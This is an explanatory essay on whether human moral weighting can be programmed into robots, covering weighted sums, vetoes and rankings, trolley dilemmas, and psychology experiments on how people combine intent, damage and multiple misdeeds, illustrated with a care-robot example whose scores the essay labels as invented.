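# Machine ethics for physical robots: can human moral weighting be written into a program?

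## What it would mean to program moral weighting into a robot

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines' own behaviour morally acceptable, as distinct from the ethics of the people who design, sell and use machines. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2025) distinguishes machine ethics, which is for robots, from robot ethics, which is for humans. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the name "machine ethics" in 1987, and for most of the time since, researchers have used formal logic and principles borrowed from moral philosophers. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a recent turn to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The field is small, and in mid-2025 Winfield knew of no ethical robot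 at work outside a laboratory.

The moral weight of a consideration is how much it counts for or against an action. People think a broken promise is bad and a broken leg is worse, and they usually have a view about what to do when they can prevent only one. A programmer who wants a robot to weigh considerations needs their weights, or a way to find them, and a separate combination rule that turns them into one verdict. Knoks and Slavkovik use an old example in which someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner passes a drowning child on the way. The verdict is to save the child, but the promise keeps its weight, which is why the friend can expect an apology.

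### Four kinds of ethical agent

Not every machine with moral effects needs to do any weighing. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorted machines and people into four groups:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount.
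- An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about many situations and works out what to do when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor recommended the explicit agent as the target for research, since full agents may never exist as machines and implicit ones are too modest an aim. In an earlier version, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. That may be right, but it changes little for the engineer, because a machine that has to choose between two harms needs some rule for choosing,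 whether or not it counts as an agent. The four kinds remain in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses their value for regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

### From possible actions to a choice

Most proposals for an explicit agent have the same basic structure. The program lists the actions open to the robot, predicts the result of each, scores each result, combines the scores where there are several, and chooses an action. *Towards the Ethical Robot*, which the computer scientist James Gips first presented at a workshop in 1991, already had most of these steps. His robot needed ways to describe the situation, generate actions, predict what each would lead to, and evaluate the predicted situation. Gips thought prediction was extremely difficult, but he considered evaluation the ethical part. Winfield's laboratory robots predict results with a consequence engine, a simulator that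 runs inside the robot.

Suppose a care robot is carrying a painkiller to Ann, a resident in pain, when its camera picks up Ben, another resident, stepping barefoot towards broken glass. The robot has three options, and its designers have scored a cut foot at −40, a fall at −100 and Ann's extra wait at −3. These scores and the chances in the table are invented for illustration.

| Action | Chance that Ben cuts his foot | Chance that the robot knocks Ben over | Ben's score | Ann's score | Sum |
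|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 70% | 0% | −28 | 0 | −28 |
| Call out a warning and carry on | 30% | 0% | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Turn and block Ben's path | 5% | 5% | −7 | −3 | −10 |

Ben's score is the sum of each harm multiplied by its chance. Blocking his path gives 5% of −40 plus 5% of −100, or −7. The robot blocks the path because this scores two points better than the next-best option.

### Changing the weights

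The last column treats Ann and Ben alike, and nothing forces a designer to do that. Gips wrote the general form as

Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ measures the welfare of person i in the predicted situation, wᵢ is the weight that the program gives to that person, and the sum runs over everyone affected. An ethical egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everybody else 0. For an altruist the agent's own weight is 0 and everyone else's is positive. Equal weights for all, with pleasure as the thing measured, give classical utilitarianism. So one line of code can hold opposed moral theories, and the difference between them sits in a list of numbers.

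Gips also considered giving more weight to people who are already badly off, which is one reply to the common objection that utilitarianism will sacrifice an unlucky few for a larger total. If Ann's welfare counts double because she is in pain, her −3 becomes −6, blocking the path comes to −13, and the robot calls out to Ben and keeps going, even though nothing about the glass has changed. Gips suspected that most people also give more weight to those they know than to strangers, since few would sacrifice a close relative so that two people in a distant country could live.

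The other half of the formula, p, is no easier to specify. Someone has to decide whether it measures pleasure, happiness or well-being, and who gets a p at all. Gips's list of doubtful cases included people in terminal comas, whales and robots. He also saw "a tremendous problem of measurement", because a program would have to predict well-being in a form that can be added up, or at least compared, across people. He thought a rule-based approach looked more promising than calculating sums.

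Researchers still program moral weighting as an explicit sum. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulated a rescue vehicle whose utilitarian version gains 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, loses 100 for each death, and loses further points for time and exposure to hazards. In their example, a user orders the vehicle to fetch a man called John. The vehicle passes near Sheila and detours to collect her because doing so raises its score, but the detour takes so long that John's deadline passes. The program compares scores only up to the moment of pick-up, and the formula has no term for the order to save John. Their "dutiful" version adds a check that rejects any detour that would make John's rescue impossible. It fetches John first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

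### Sums, vetoes and rankings

That check works as a veto, a rule that forbids an action however strong the reasons for it. The case for vetoes starts from the fact that enough small items in a sum outweigh a large one. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which an injury scores −10 and a death −100. Ten injuries are then as bad as one death, which hardly anyone believes.

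In the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone at a switch can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. A program that only counted deaths would treat the two cases identically, but Wallach reports in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that most people would throw the switch and only a small percentage would push. Adding a veto on pushing to the program would reproduce that pattern.

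A strict ranking is a third kind of combination rule. Asimov's three laws are the famous example. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. A lower law matters only when the higher ones allow more than one action, so no number of orders can outweigh one injury to a human.

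A ranking of norms can be written as a sum with very unequal weights. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this in *MoralityGym*, a set of trolley-like test environments for learning programs. In one scenario the robot can do nothing (five deaths), flip a switch (three deaths) or push a bystander (one death). Each action gets a mark between 0 and 1 on two norms, one against personally causing harm and one for keeping deaths down. When the norm against personal harm ranks first, its weight is 200 and the other norm's is 1. By the paper's definitions, doing nothing then scores 200 points, flipping the switch 200.4 and pushing the bystander 0.8, so the best policy flips the switch. If the order of the norms is reversed, the totals are 1, 81 and 160, and the best policy pushes the bystander.

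The factor of 200 comes from a setting for the smallest difference that the designers regard as significant, here one hundredth. Below about half of that, the ranking is no longer strict. A 0.4% chance of personally harming someone lowers the score by 0.8 points, which a large enough gain on the lower norm can outweigh. This matters because robots constantly deal with small risks. Without such a threshold, though, even the smallest risk under the top rule overrides everything below it. Moor described what this would mean under the first law. Robots might have to roam the world preventing harm, and a robot assistant would keep interfering with its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk.

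The care robot acts differently under each rule, though its predictions are the same. If injury ranks above waiting, the program compares only Ben's scores, and the robot blocks his path even if Ann must then wait an hour. A veto on moving into the path of a walking resident removes that option, so the robot calls out instead. The ranking gives an answer only because somebody put Ann's pain in a lower rank. Under Asimov's first law her pain is also a harm, so the same law covers both residents and the order of the laws can't decide between them. The program again needs weights to compare harms within a rank. Fisher, List and colleagues raise the general form of this difficulty in *Engineering Moral Machines* when they ask what a machine should do if it can avoid either a grave harm to one person or a lesser harm to several.

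Vetoes can also fail when every available action breaks one. Kolker and colleagues note that a planning framework that maximises reward subject to a moral principle may find no acceptable solution. One answer, which Gips took from the philosopher W. D. Ross, is to treat rules as prima facie duties, each binding unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. Engineers of automated cars have reached a similar answer. In *Embodied AI in Action*, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) want regulators to accept an open hierarchy of principles in which safety can override traffic law, so that a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard.

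### Writing rules or training on examples

Where do the rules or weights come from? Fisher and colleagues, reporting on a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, distinguish two approaches. The constraint-based or top-down approach identifies rules or principles in advance and makes the system check its actions against them. The training or bottom-up approach gives the system many examples of moral problems with the right answers attached, and lets it learn to recognise and handle new ones. Hybrids combine the two. (Winfield's 2025 talk attaches "top-down" and "bottom-up" the other way round, but the seminar's usage is the common one.)

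If a robot's moral reasoning is written as symbolic rules, engineers can in principle prove mathematically that it works as they intended. But somebody has to formalise morality first, and moral rules are vague, depend on context and conflict with one another. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds that no ethical theory is widely enough accepted for engineers simply to implement it.

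Training does not require a finished theory. Delphi, a language model cited in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), learned from 1.7 million human annotations. But training is slow and error-prone, people disagree about which answers belong in the examples, and the finished system may be unable to explain its choices. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that reinforcement learning with a single moral reward leaves only one respect in which an action can be good or bad, whereas promises and harms seem to be different kinds of reason, "something more than mere numbers". A designer can give each kind its own reward, but that brings back the question of how to combine them.

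Programming moral weighting into a robot may not have to wait until philosophers finish their work. Kai Spiekermann pointed out at the Dagstuhl seminar that nobody expects people to have a complete moral code. Moor replies similarly to the worry that ethics has no algorithm, noting that people act well without one and that computers often have procedures that give acceptable answers where no procedure gives the best. This is a fair defence of trying, but it leaves open how good the acceptable answers will be.

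### What a body adds

Most of the above also applies to a program that gives advice on a screen, but a robot has less time. Ben is perhaps two seconds from the glass, and if the program needs ten to compare its options, the result is the same as deciding to carry on. Fisher and colleagues observe that moral philosophy has no well-developed account of how to act rightly with limited information and computing power. They ask whether simple rules might then do better than a search for the best outcome, which could well be true for a robot in a corridor.

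The robot's information is also less reliable than the exact percentages in the table. Li and colleagues list degraded sensors, changing light and people moving through the workspace among the conditions that disrupt robots that performed well in tests. Suppose the camera has misjudged Ben's distance and the true chance of knocking him over is 10% instead of 5%. Blocking his path then scores −15, so the warning, at −12, would have been the better choice. Ben also reacts to what the robot does, and may turn into its path when he hears the warning.

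*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of care robotics, points out that once a system's decisions take physical form, the damage can go beyond bad information to bodies, relationships and treatment. Some of that damage is permanent, which *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) stresses in arguing for defences that act before the harm occurs. Ann's painkiller can still work if it arrives late, but an old man's broken hip may never mend properly, and the robot's sum accounts for this only if the designers considered it when they chose −100. Because Ben keeps moving, the robot also has to score its options again from their new positions.

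## How people weigh a single action

The care robot's table scored only what would probably happen to Ann and Ben. When people judge an action, they also consider what the agent believed and wanted, whether it did the harm or let it happen, and whether the harm was a means to something or a side effect. A program that copies their verdicts would need all of this as input, along with the rule people use to combine it. Psychologists have been looking for that rule since the 1970s, with partial success.

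### Belief, desire and damage

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two friends who drive home drunk from the same bar. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter hits and kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet it would feel odd to punish them equally.

To separate the effects of desire, belief and outcome, Cushman wrote stories in which the three varied independently. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, she either thinks the heat will reach it or doesn't, and her partner either gets burned or happens to let go first. Cushman gave eight such stories, each in eight versions, to volunteers on a website. One group of 160 rated how wrong the behaviour was on a seven-point scale, and another 160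 rated how much blame the person deserved.

| Factor | Share of the variation in wrongness | Share of the variation in blame |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that harm would follow | 62% | 50% |
| Desire for harm | 21% | 13% |
| Actual harm | 3% | 22% |

Belief counted for more than desire in both columns. Cushman finds it intuitive that a host who serves a cake believing it is poisonous does wrong, even without wishing the guest harm, and that a host who merely hopes the cake is poisonous, with no reason to think so, does not. A robot's prediction is its nearest equivalent to a belief, so a designer who wanted to copy judgments of wrongness would make the verdict depend heavily on the probabilities the robot had calculated and hardly at all on the outcome.

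The percentages depend on how much each factor varied in the stories, so they can't be used directly as weights in a program. If Jenny's partner had died instead of burning a hand, actual harm would probably have explained a larger percentage.

The three factors were more nearly additive than Cushman expected. Standard theories held that blame requires a person to both cause a harm and intend it. If so, the effect of one factor should depend strongly on the other, but it hardly did. People even gave a little blame for harm that the agent neither wanted nor foresaw.

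A further experiment found an exception. People blamed a failed attacker less if the victim was harmed in some other way than if the victim escaped harm altogether. A program that adds a term for intent to a term for damage can't reproduce this, because blame rises if the program counts the damage and stays the same if it doesn't. Cushman's explanation is that people use two separate processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an action and consider the mental state of the person who took it.

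### Testing for an algebraic rule

The psychologist Norman Anderson could test whether people's judgments follow an algebraic rule without first knowing what numbers they attach to each factor. The experimenter varies two factors, such as intent and damage, collects a rating for every combination, and plots the ratings against intent, with a separate curve for each level of damage. If people add the factors, the gap between the curves for heavy and light damage is the same at every level of intent, so the curves are parallel. If people multiply them, the gap widens as the intent gets worse.

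In *Moral Algebra of Harm and Recompense*, Hommers and Anderson asked students in San Diego to imagine that another collector had ruined some of their stamps, and to mark the punishment he deserved on a 20-point scale. The collector had spilled a drink despite taking great care, left an open inkpot on the table after a warning, or poured ink on a stamp in a fury because its owner would not trade it. He had ruined either two stamps or ten. The curves of the students' ratings were almost exactly parallel, which means that the greater damage added about the same amount of punishment whatever the intent. This fits a rule that earlier studies by Leon, Surber and Grueneich had supported, and that Hommers and Anderson write as "Punishment = Intent + Damage".

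The plus sign is misleading, since they take the rule to be an average:

Punishment = w × Intent + (1 − w) × Damage

where w is the relative weight of intent. A sum and an average both give parallel curves, so telling them apart takes a second test, in which people also judge from intent alone. Suppose that on this basis they give an accident 4 points and a deliberate act 18, and that light damage has a value of 10 (the numbers are invented). With equal weights, learning that the damage was light moves the accident up to 7 and the deliberate act down to 14. Under a sum, the same piece of news has to push both verdicts in the same direction. In Hommers and Anderson's second experiment the curves crossed, as an average predicts.

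Adding another bad fact always makes a sum worse, but adding a mildly bad fact to an average can make a very bad act look better. A program that followed the plus sign and added the facts would therefore judge deliberate acts that cause slight damage too harshly.

The evidence for averaging rests on a crossing found with ten students. The crossing could also appear if people were adding, because those who hear only about a furious man pouring ink may imagine more than two ruined stamps, while those who hear only about a careful man's accident may imagine fewer. Learning that two stamps were ruined would then move the verdicts in opposite directions. Hommers and Anderson reply that imagined damage would have acted just like stated damage and removed the crossing, but their reply works only if people imagine the same damage whatever the man's intent.

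The parallel curves are better supported, because Cushman found nearly additive effects with different stories and far more people. The pattern also appears outside student samples. *Relationships between punishment, damage, and intent to harm in the incarcerated* compared people who had served prison terms with people who had no criminal record, and found no fundamental difference in how they combined damage and intent.

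### Inputs that affect each other

An equation of this sort assumes that a program can fill in intent and damage separately. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, shows that people's judgments of one affect their judgments of the other. In studies by Joshua Knobe, people called a side effect intentional when it harmed the environment and unintentional when it helped. Mark Alicke described a driver who causes an accident while speeding home to hide either cocaine or an anniversary present. People thought the driver hiding cocaine was more reckless, even though the driving and the crash were the same.

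Severe damage also affects the judgment in two ways. Observers infer from it that the agent was careless, and they punish severe damage more even after the experimenters account for that inference. Carelessness is therefore another input, and it is important in accidents, where there is no bad intent to weigh. It may be the easiest mental input to program, because observers can tell whether someone took precautions more easily than they can tell what that person wanted. A robot can log its own speed, its distance from Ben and whether it called out.

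Kupfer and colleagues propose that the weight of intention varies so much because people consider a wrongdoer's state of mind when an accurate answer is worth the effort, and otherwise judge by results. Adults doing a second mental task still recognise an accident as an accident, but judge it more harshly. Strong partisans in the United States made less allowance for a good excuse when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies did, though context mattered everywhere.

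The model organises existing findings but gives no numbers, so a programmer can't get a weight for intention from it. It also gives reason to doubt that a single weight exists. The ratings a designer collects will depend on who gives them, whom they are about, and how much time the raters had.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people judge the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem very differently, but the two cases differ in several ways at once. In the footbridge case, the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley, while in the switch case, the death on the side track is a side effect. Pushing someone is also more violent and personal than throwing a switch. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) describes two explanations. John Mikhail varied the causal structure of trolley cases and found that people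 respond to fine distinctions, such as those between means and side effects and between doing and allowing. Joshua Greene and colleagues attribute the difference to an emotional reaction against harm at close quarters.

Bartels's first study tested how much wording and numbers affect people's choices. Seventy-one students answered 14 dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby whose noise will bring enemy soldiers to a cellar full of hidden villagers. Some versions added a vivid description of the baby struggling to breathe. Others raised the number of people at risk from 6 to 20. On a scale from 0 (refuse to harm) to 1 (harm one to save the rest), the average was 0.45 for the standard versions, 0.37 for the vivid ones and 0.54 for those with more lives at stake. Students who agreed more strongly with rules against harming people, and those who said they trusted their intuitions, were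 less willing to sacrifice anyone.

So people weigh both rules and results. Bartels also reports a more extreme case from Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon, in which billions of people will die of a virus unless someone pushes the man. Sixty-eight per cent said pushing him breaks a moral rule, but only 24% said it was wrong all things considered. For many people, then, results can outweigh even the rule against pushing.

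Bartels's other two studies concern acts and omissions, and their result is awkward for anyone who wants to collect human judgments as data. In one problem, an official must decide whether to open a dam. If it stays closed, 20 species of fish upstream die out. Opening it saves them but kills 16 species downstream. There were seven such problems, involving children, jobs and trees among other things. In each, acting destroyed 80% of what was at stake and doing nothing destroyed all of it. Some students held what psychologists call a protected value, meaning they thought no benefit could justify destroying the thing at stake.

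When 48 students judged each decision by itself, approval on an eight-point scale came out like this:

| | Official acts (80% lost) | Official does nothing (100% lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater has no protected value | 5.39 | 4.17 |
| Rater has a protected value | 4.30 | 4.07 |

A protected value lowered approval of acting by more than a point but left approval of doing nothing almost unchanged. When 32 of the same students saw both decisions side by side about two months later, they now clearly preferred acting in all seven problems, whether or not they held a protected value.

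A designer who asked people about single acts might conclude that they want a veto on killing fish, but would conclude otherwise after showing the same people both options. A robot that compares predicted results always has the options side by side, which is a reason to ask people to compare them too. That reason isn't conclusive, because setting 80% next to 100% draws attention to the numbers, and someone who believes in the rule could object that this is how people get talked out of it.

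### Compromise answers

The usual dilemmas offer only two choices, such as to push or not to push. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, designed one that also allows choices in between. Country A is certain to win its war against country B but must decide how. If it fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million conscripted soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians by bombing, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also bomb fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

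The experimenters put 21 versions of this choice to 1,745 American adults, with the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed ranging from 1.17 to 7. Each person went through the set twice, once as described and once with the story changed so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Seventy-one per cent gave compromise answers in at least one round. People chose to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

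Guzmán and colleagues propose a model with three unconscious processes. One weighs the conflicting values and builds a "rightness function", a temporary ranking of every outcome the person can conceive of, possible or not. Another works out, in parallel, which outcomes are available. The last picks the highest-ranked available outcome, and the person experiences the result as a feeling that this outcome is right.

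They fitted such a function to the average answers. For the version in which neither side had chosen the war, it is very nearly

v = √(0.61c) + √(0.39s)

where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, in millions. Applied to the example above, with numbers rounded to whole millions as participants saw them, it can be set against a plain sum with the same two weights:

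| Civilians spared (c) | Soldiers saved (s) | Rightness, v | Plain sum, 0.61c + 0.39s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.56 | **2.44** |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 3 | **2.19** | 2.39 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.53 | 2.34 |

With the square roots, each further million lives in one group adds less to the total than the million before, so a balanced outcome scores highest. A plain sum is highest at an extreme whenever one good trades against another at a fixed rate, apart from ties and rounding. This is true of Gips's Σ wᵢpᵢ if every life within a group has the same weight, so a robot that used it could not give the compromise answers that most of these people gave. This is easy to fix, because a curved function is no harder to program than a linear one.

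The weight on civilians also changed with the story. It fell from 0.61 to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues present these results as evidence against Greene's dual-process account, in which a fast emotional system forbids harming an innocent person while slow reasoning compares how many lives each option saves. Cushman and Greene had suggested that the emotional command can't be traded off against other goals, though they called the idea speculative. If so, compromises should be rare mistakes, because a compromise such as bombing a million civilians breaks the ban and still fails to save the most lives. People making such mistakes would also contradict themselves, ranking one outcome above another in one scenario and below it in the next. The 21 scenarios allow up to 152 such contradictions, and random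 answers produce a median of 61. In the version where neither side had chosen the war, 59% of the people who compromised made none.

The experimenters don't think careful reasoning could explain that consistency, because a person would have to keep track of as many as 435 comparisons. They also say that no inflexible rule can yield consistent compromises, which goes too far. Someone who always chose the midpoint between the two extremes would, apart from rounding, never contradict themselves, because a person maximising c × s would make exactly the same choices. The midpoint rule can't be the whole explanation, since on average people shifted towards the soldiers when bombing saved more of them. But a habit of going about halfway and then leaning towards the better trade-off might produce much of the same data without any hidden optimiser.

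The case against an absolute ban is stronger than the case for the particular mechanism. But the participants were choosing round numbers in a distant war, and Bartels's vivid dilemmas suggest that emotion would have influenced them more if they had pictured one of the civilians. Some participants did answer as if a ban applied. Fourteen per cent refused to sacrifice any civilians in any of the 21 scenarios, and the figure rose to 36% when the soldiers were volunteers.

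### Wrong, forbidden or blameworthy

These experiments measured different judgments. Cushman asked about wrongness and blame, Hommers and Anderson about punishment, Bartels about approval, and Guzmán and colleagues about what felt morally right. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, argues that researchers have treated different kinds of moral judgment as one, and divides them into four classes. Evaluations are judgments that something is good or bad, and can apply to anything, including a broken leg. Norm judgments are about what is permitted, required or forbidden, usually before anyone has acted. Wrongness judgments are about intentional acts that have broken a moral norm. Blame is directed at a person and draws on the most information: who caused the event, whether they meant to, what reasons they had and, if it was an accident, whether they could and should have prevented it.

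In one study that Malle describes, 65% of participants said it was permissible to switch the trolley. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called switching wrong, but 49% did. Other researchers have found hardly any difference between the two terms. Malle questions their methods because they asked about acts already performed and used sliding scales for judgments that people treat as yes-or-no.

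Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, blame the stories instead. They ran four experiments with 1,438 people, using everyday situations in which nobody has a duty to be kind. A plane passenger refuses to swap seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. A man mows his lawn early on a Sunday although he knows it will probably wake the neighbours. Someone does not offer a kidney to a cousin who needs one. On 100-point scales, people on average placed such behaviour about 8 points towards "wrong" and 13 points towards "permissible". Whether the story described an act or an omission made little difference. People also judged behaviour bad but permissible when more was at stake, as when a landowner with a well refuses water to a town in a drought.

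Judgments of permissibility and wrongness were also related to different factors. People found an act more permissible the more they thought the person had a right to do it, but this did not predict how wrong they found it. Wrongness was related to whether a good or a bad person would do such a thing. The effects are modest, and the link with rights is a correlation, so finding an act permissible might lead people to think the person had a right to do it. Murray and colleagues found no similar split in sacrificial dilemmas, which fits poorly with Malle's trolley figures. If Murray and colleagues are right, trolley problems are poorly suited to studying this distinction, which a care robot would meet every day.

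A programmer has to decide which of these judgments to copy, and each suits a different part of a program. Permissibility is judged before the act and is mostly yes or no, so it resembles a veto. Wrongness can help to rank the remaining options. Blame is a bad guide to choosing because it depends partly on luck. Suppose the robot blocks Ben's path at a 5% risk of knocking him over, and he falls. The fall doesn't make the choice worse, but people would probably blame the robot more for it, assuming they blame robots as they blame people. A program trained on blame ratings could therefore learn to avoid the option that was best given the risks.

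Permissibility ratings raise a separate problem because people might permit some behaviour in one another that they would not permit in a robot. The passenger may refuse to move because the seat is his, and the cousin may keep a kidney because it is part of her body. A care robot has no seat or kidney to keep, and it is hard to see what right it would be exercising if it declined to help Ben.

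## How people weigh several actions together

By the end of a shift, the care robot may have brought Ann her painkiller, bumped Ben's shin and woken a third resident. Each action can have its own score, but judging the whole shift also requires a rule for combining the scores. People make overall judgments like this about one another all the time, and psychologists have tried to identify the rule they use by asking volunteers to rate actions one at a time and then together.

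### Four candidate rules

Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, asked 81 students in Los Angeles to rate 16 misdeeds on a nine-point scale. He then reversed the scale, so that 9 meant "not particularly bad or wrong" and 1 meant "extremely evil". Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth was rated the mildest, averaging 8.79. Poisoning a neighbour's dog because its barking is a nuisance was rated the worst, averaging 1.95. Pocketing the tip that another customer left for a waitress averaged 4.85, and spreading rumours that an acquaintance is a sexual pervert averaged 3.27.

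The formulas below are ways to calculate how bad it is to poison the dog and also keep the dime. In them, s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two acts, d is the difference between the scores, and both acts have equal weight.

| Rule | Formula | Score for dog and dime |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of wrongs | 9 − [(9 − s₁) + (9 − s₂)] | 1.74 |
| Average | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 5.37 |
| Worst act | the lower of s₁ and s₂ | 1.95 |
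| Range model | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 + ωd / (s₁ + s₂) | 3.71 or 2.05 |

The sum adds up how far each act falls below 9, which is 7.05 points for poisoning the dog and 0.21 for keeping the dime. The pair comes out slightly worse than the poisoning alone, which seems right. But by the same sum, keeping 34 dimes would be worse than poisoning a dog, just as ten injuries came out as bad as a death in the example from Kolker and colleagues.

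The average errs in the opposite direction, giving the pair a score of 5.37, about as bad as giving money to a cause one doesn't believe in to escape criticism, which the students rated at 5.33. A robot that judged its conduct by a plain average could make a grave wrong count as less bad by adding a trivial one, and a second dime would reduce it further. The worst-act rule prevents this, but it also treats someone who poisons the dog and spreads the rumours as no worse than someone who only poisons the dog.

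The range model averages the moral values of the two acts, then lowers the result when those values are far apart. The size of the reduction depends on ω, a negative number that Birnbaum estimated from ratings of pairs. In his first experiment, ω was −2.61. He and two colleagues had first proposed the model for judgments of physical stimuli.

The table gives two answers because the printed equation has no factor of 2 in its last term, but Birnbaum tests it on a graph whose axis is 2d / (s₁ + s₂). If ω is the coefficient in the printed equation, the dog and the dime score 3.71, which is 1.66 points below the average. If ω is the slope on the graph, the penalty doubles and the pair scores 2.05, almost as bad as the poisoning alone.

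Anyone who wanted to program the model would have to choose between the printed equation and the doubled penalty. With the printed equation, no pair of the 16 misdeeds scores lower than the worse misdeed in it does alone. With the doubled penalty, 13 of the 15 pairs that include the misdeed involving the dog score lower than that misdeed alone, which is closer to the ordinary view that two wrongs are worse than one.

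### Misdeeds in pairs

To find out which rule people follow, Birnbaum gave 100 students 25 pairs of misdeeds and another 38 students 64 pairs, and asked how wrong it would be to do both. The averaging model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at .938 in the first experiment and .952 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match. Birnbaum thought this good enough for practical prediction but rejected the model, because almost any rule that rates a pair as worse when either act gets worse will produce a high correlation.

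A better test is whether the curves are parallel, as they were when Hommers and Anderson varied intent and damage. In Birnbaum's data they weren't. The second act affected the rating heavily after a mild first act, but much less after a very bad one. Of the 100 students in the first experiment, 85 individually showed this pattern, and in both experiments it was far too strong to be chance. Neither a sum nor an average fits these ratings, since both require parallel curves.

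The worst-act rule predicts an extreme form of this pattern, because a milder act can't change the score of a pair that includes the dog. Birnbaum didn't test that rule. His range model left less than half as much error as the additive models did, and ω was about the same in the second experiment (−2.32) as in the first.

Birnbaum checked in three ways whether the students had run out of room at the bad end of the scale, in which case a second wrong could have added to their disapproval without changing the rating. He dropped every pair that contained either of the two worst acts in the first experiment, relabelled the end point of the scale in the second experiment from "seriously wrong" to "extremely evil", and rescaled the ratings mathematically to fit the averaging model as closely as possible. The curves still spread apart each time.

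So people rate a pair of acts closer to the worse one than averaging would predict. Birnbaum's preferred explanation is that people have a more exact idea of how bad a serious wrong is than a mild one. When they judge the two together, they look for a rating that suits both and end up near the act they are surer about. This explanation depends on a statistical rescaling of the ratings. But in the raw ratings, the students agreed more closely about the dime (a standard deviation of 0.68) than about the dog (1.46), though that may only be because so many of them put the dime at the end of the scale.

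He also considers the simpler idea that serious wrongs get more weight in the average, perhaps because they call for punishment or because they are rarer and so more informative. A version in which weight changed steadily with seriousness fitted the first experiment as well as the range model did, but fitted the second less well. A programmer might still choose it, since a weighted average is easy to understand and can't fall below the worse act's rating. To reach 3.71 for the dog and the dime, the dog would need about 74% of the weight.

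More recent work gives the plain average more support. In the Cognitive Science Society's *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, Justin Landy and Alexander Perry summarise five studies of how people judge someone's character from traits such as honesty and compassion. They conclude that the overall judgment is roughly an unweighted average of whatever people know about the person. That may be true of traits, which describe what somebody usually does, but not of single acts. Birnbaum also found a rough average before he looked at the errors.

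People may not all use the same rule. Forsyth (1985), in *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, grouped people by how idealistic they were and how far they thought morality was relative. An average with unequal weights described the judgments of two groups that were high in idealism. When an act had an extremely bad consequence, these groups discounted the fact that the person had followed a moral norm.

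### Making amends

Birnbaum's pairs were all made up of two wrongs. When one of the acts is good, the simplest case is repair, where the person who did the damage makes up for it. Hommers and Anderson studied this by having the offender in their story about ruined stamps replace none, half or all of them.

In an experiment with 18 students, replacing the ruined stamps changed the punishment about four times as much as the number of stamps ruined did, and about twice as much as whether the man had ruined them by accident or on purpose. Hommers and Anderson call this paradoxical, because the replacements are worth no more than the stamps. A short calculation supports them. The man ruined either 2 stamps or 16. If punishment depended only on how many stamps were still missing at the end, full replacement would reduce that number by 9 on average, and ruining 16 stamps instead of 2 would raise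 it by 7 on average. Replacement should then have mattered only about 1.3 times as much as damage.

Replacement also reduced punishment by more points when the damage was greater, so the effects of damage and replacement don't simply add. People may take a fixed percentage off the punishment, which would be a multiplying rule. Hommers and Anderson argue instead for an averaging rule, in which fuller replacement gets more weight as well as a better value. Their evidence is again a crossing of curves in an experiment with ten students, so it remains uncertain which rule is right. They found the size of the effect repeatedly, so that result is more secure.

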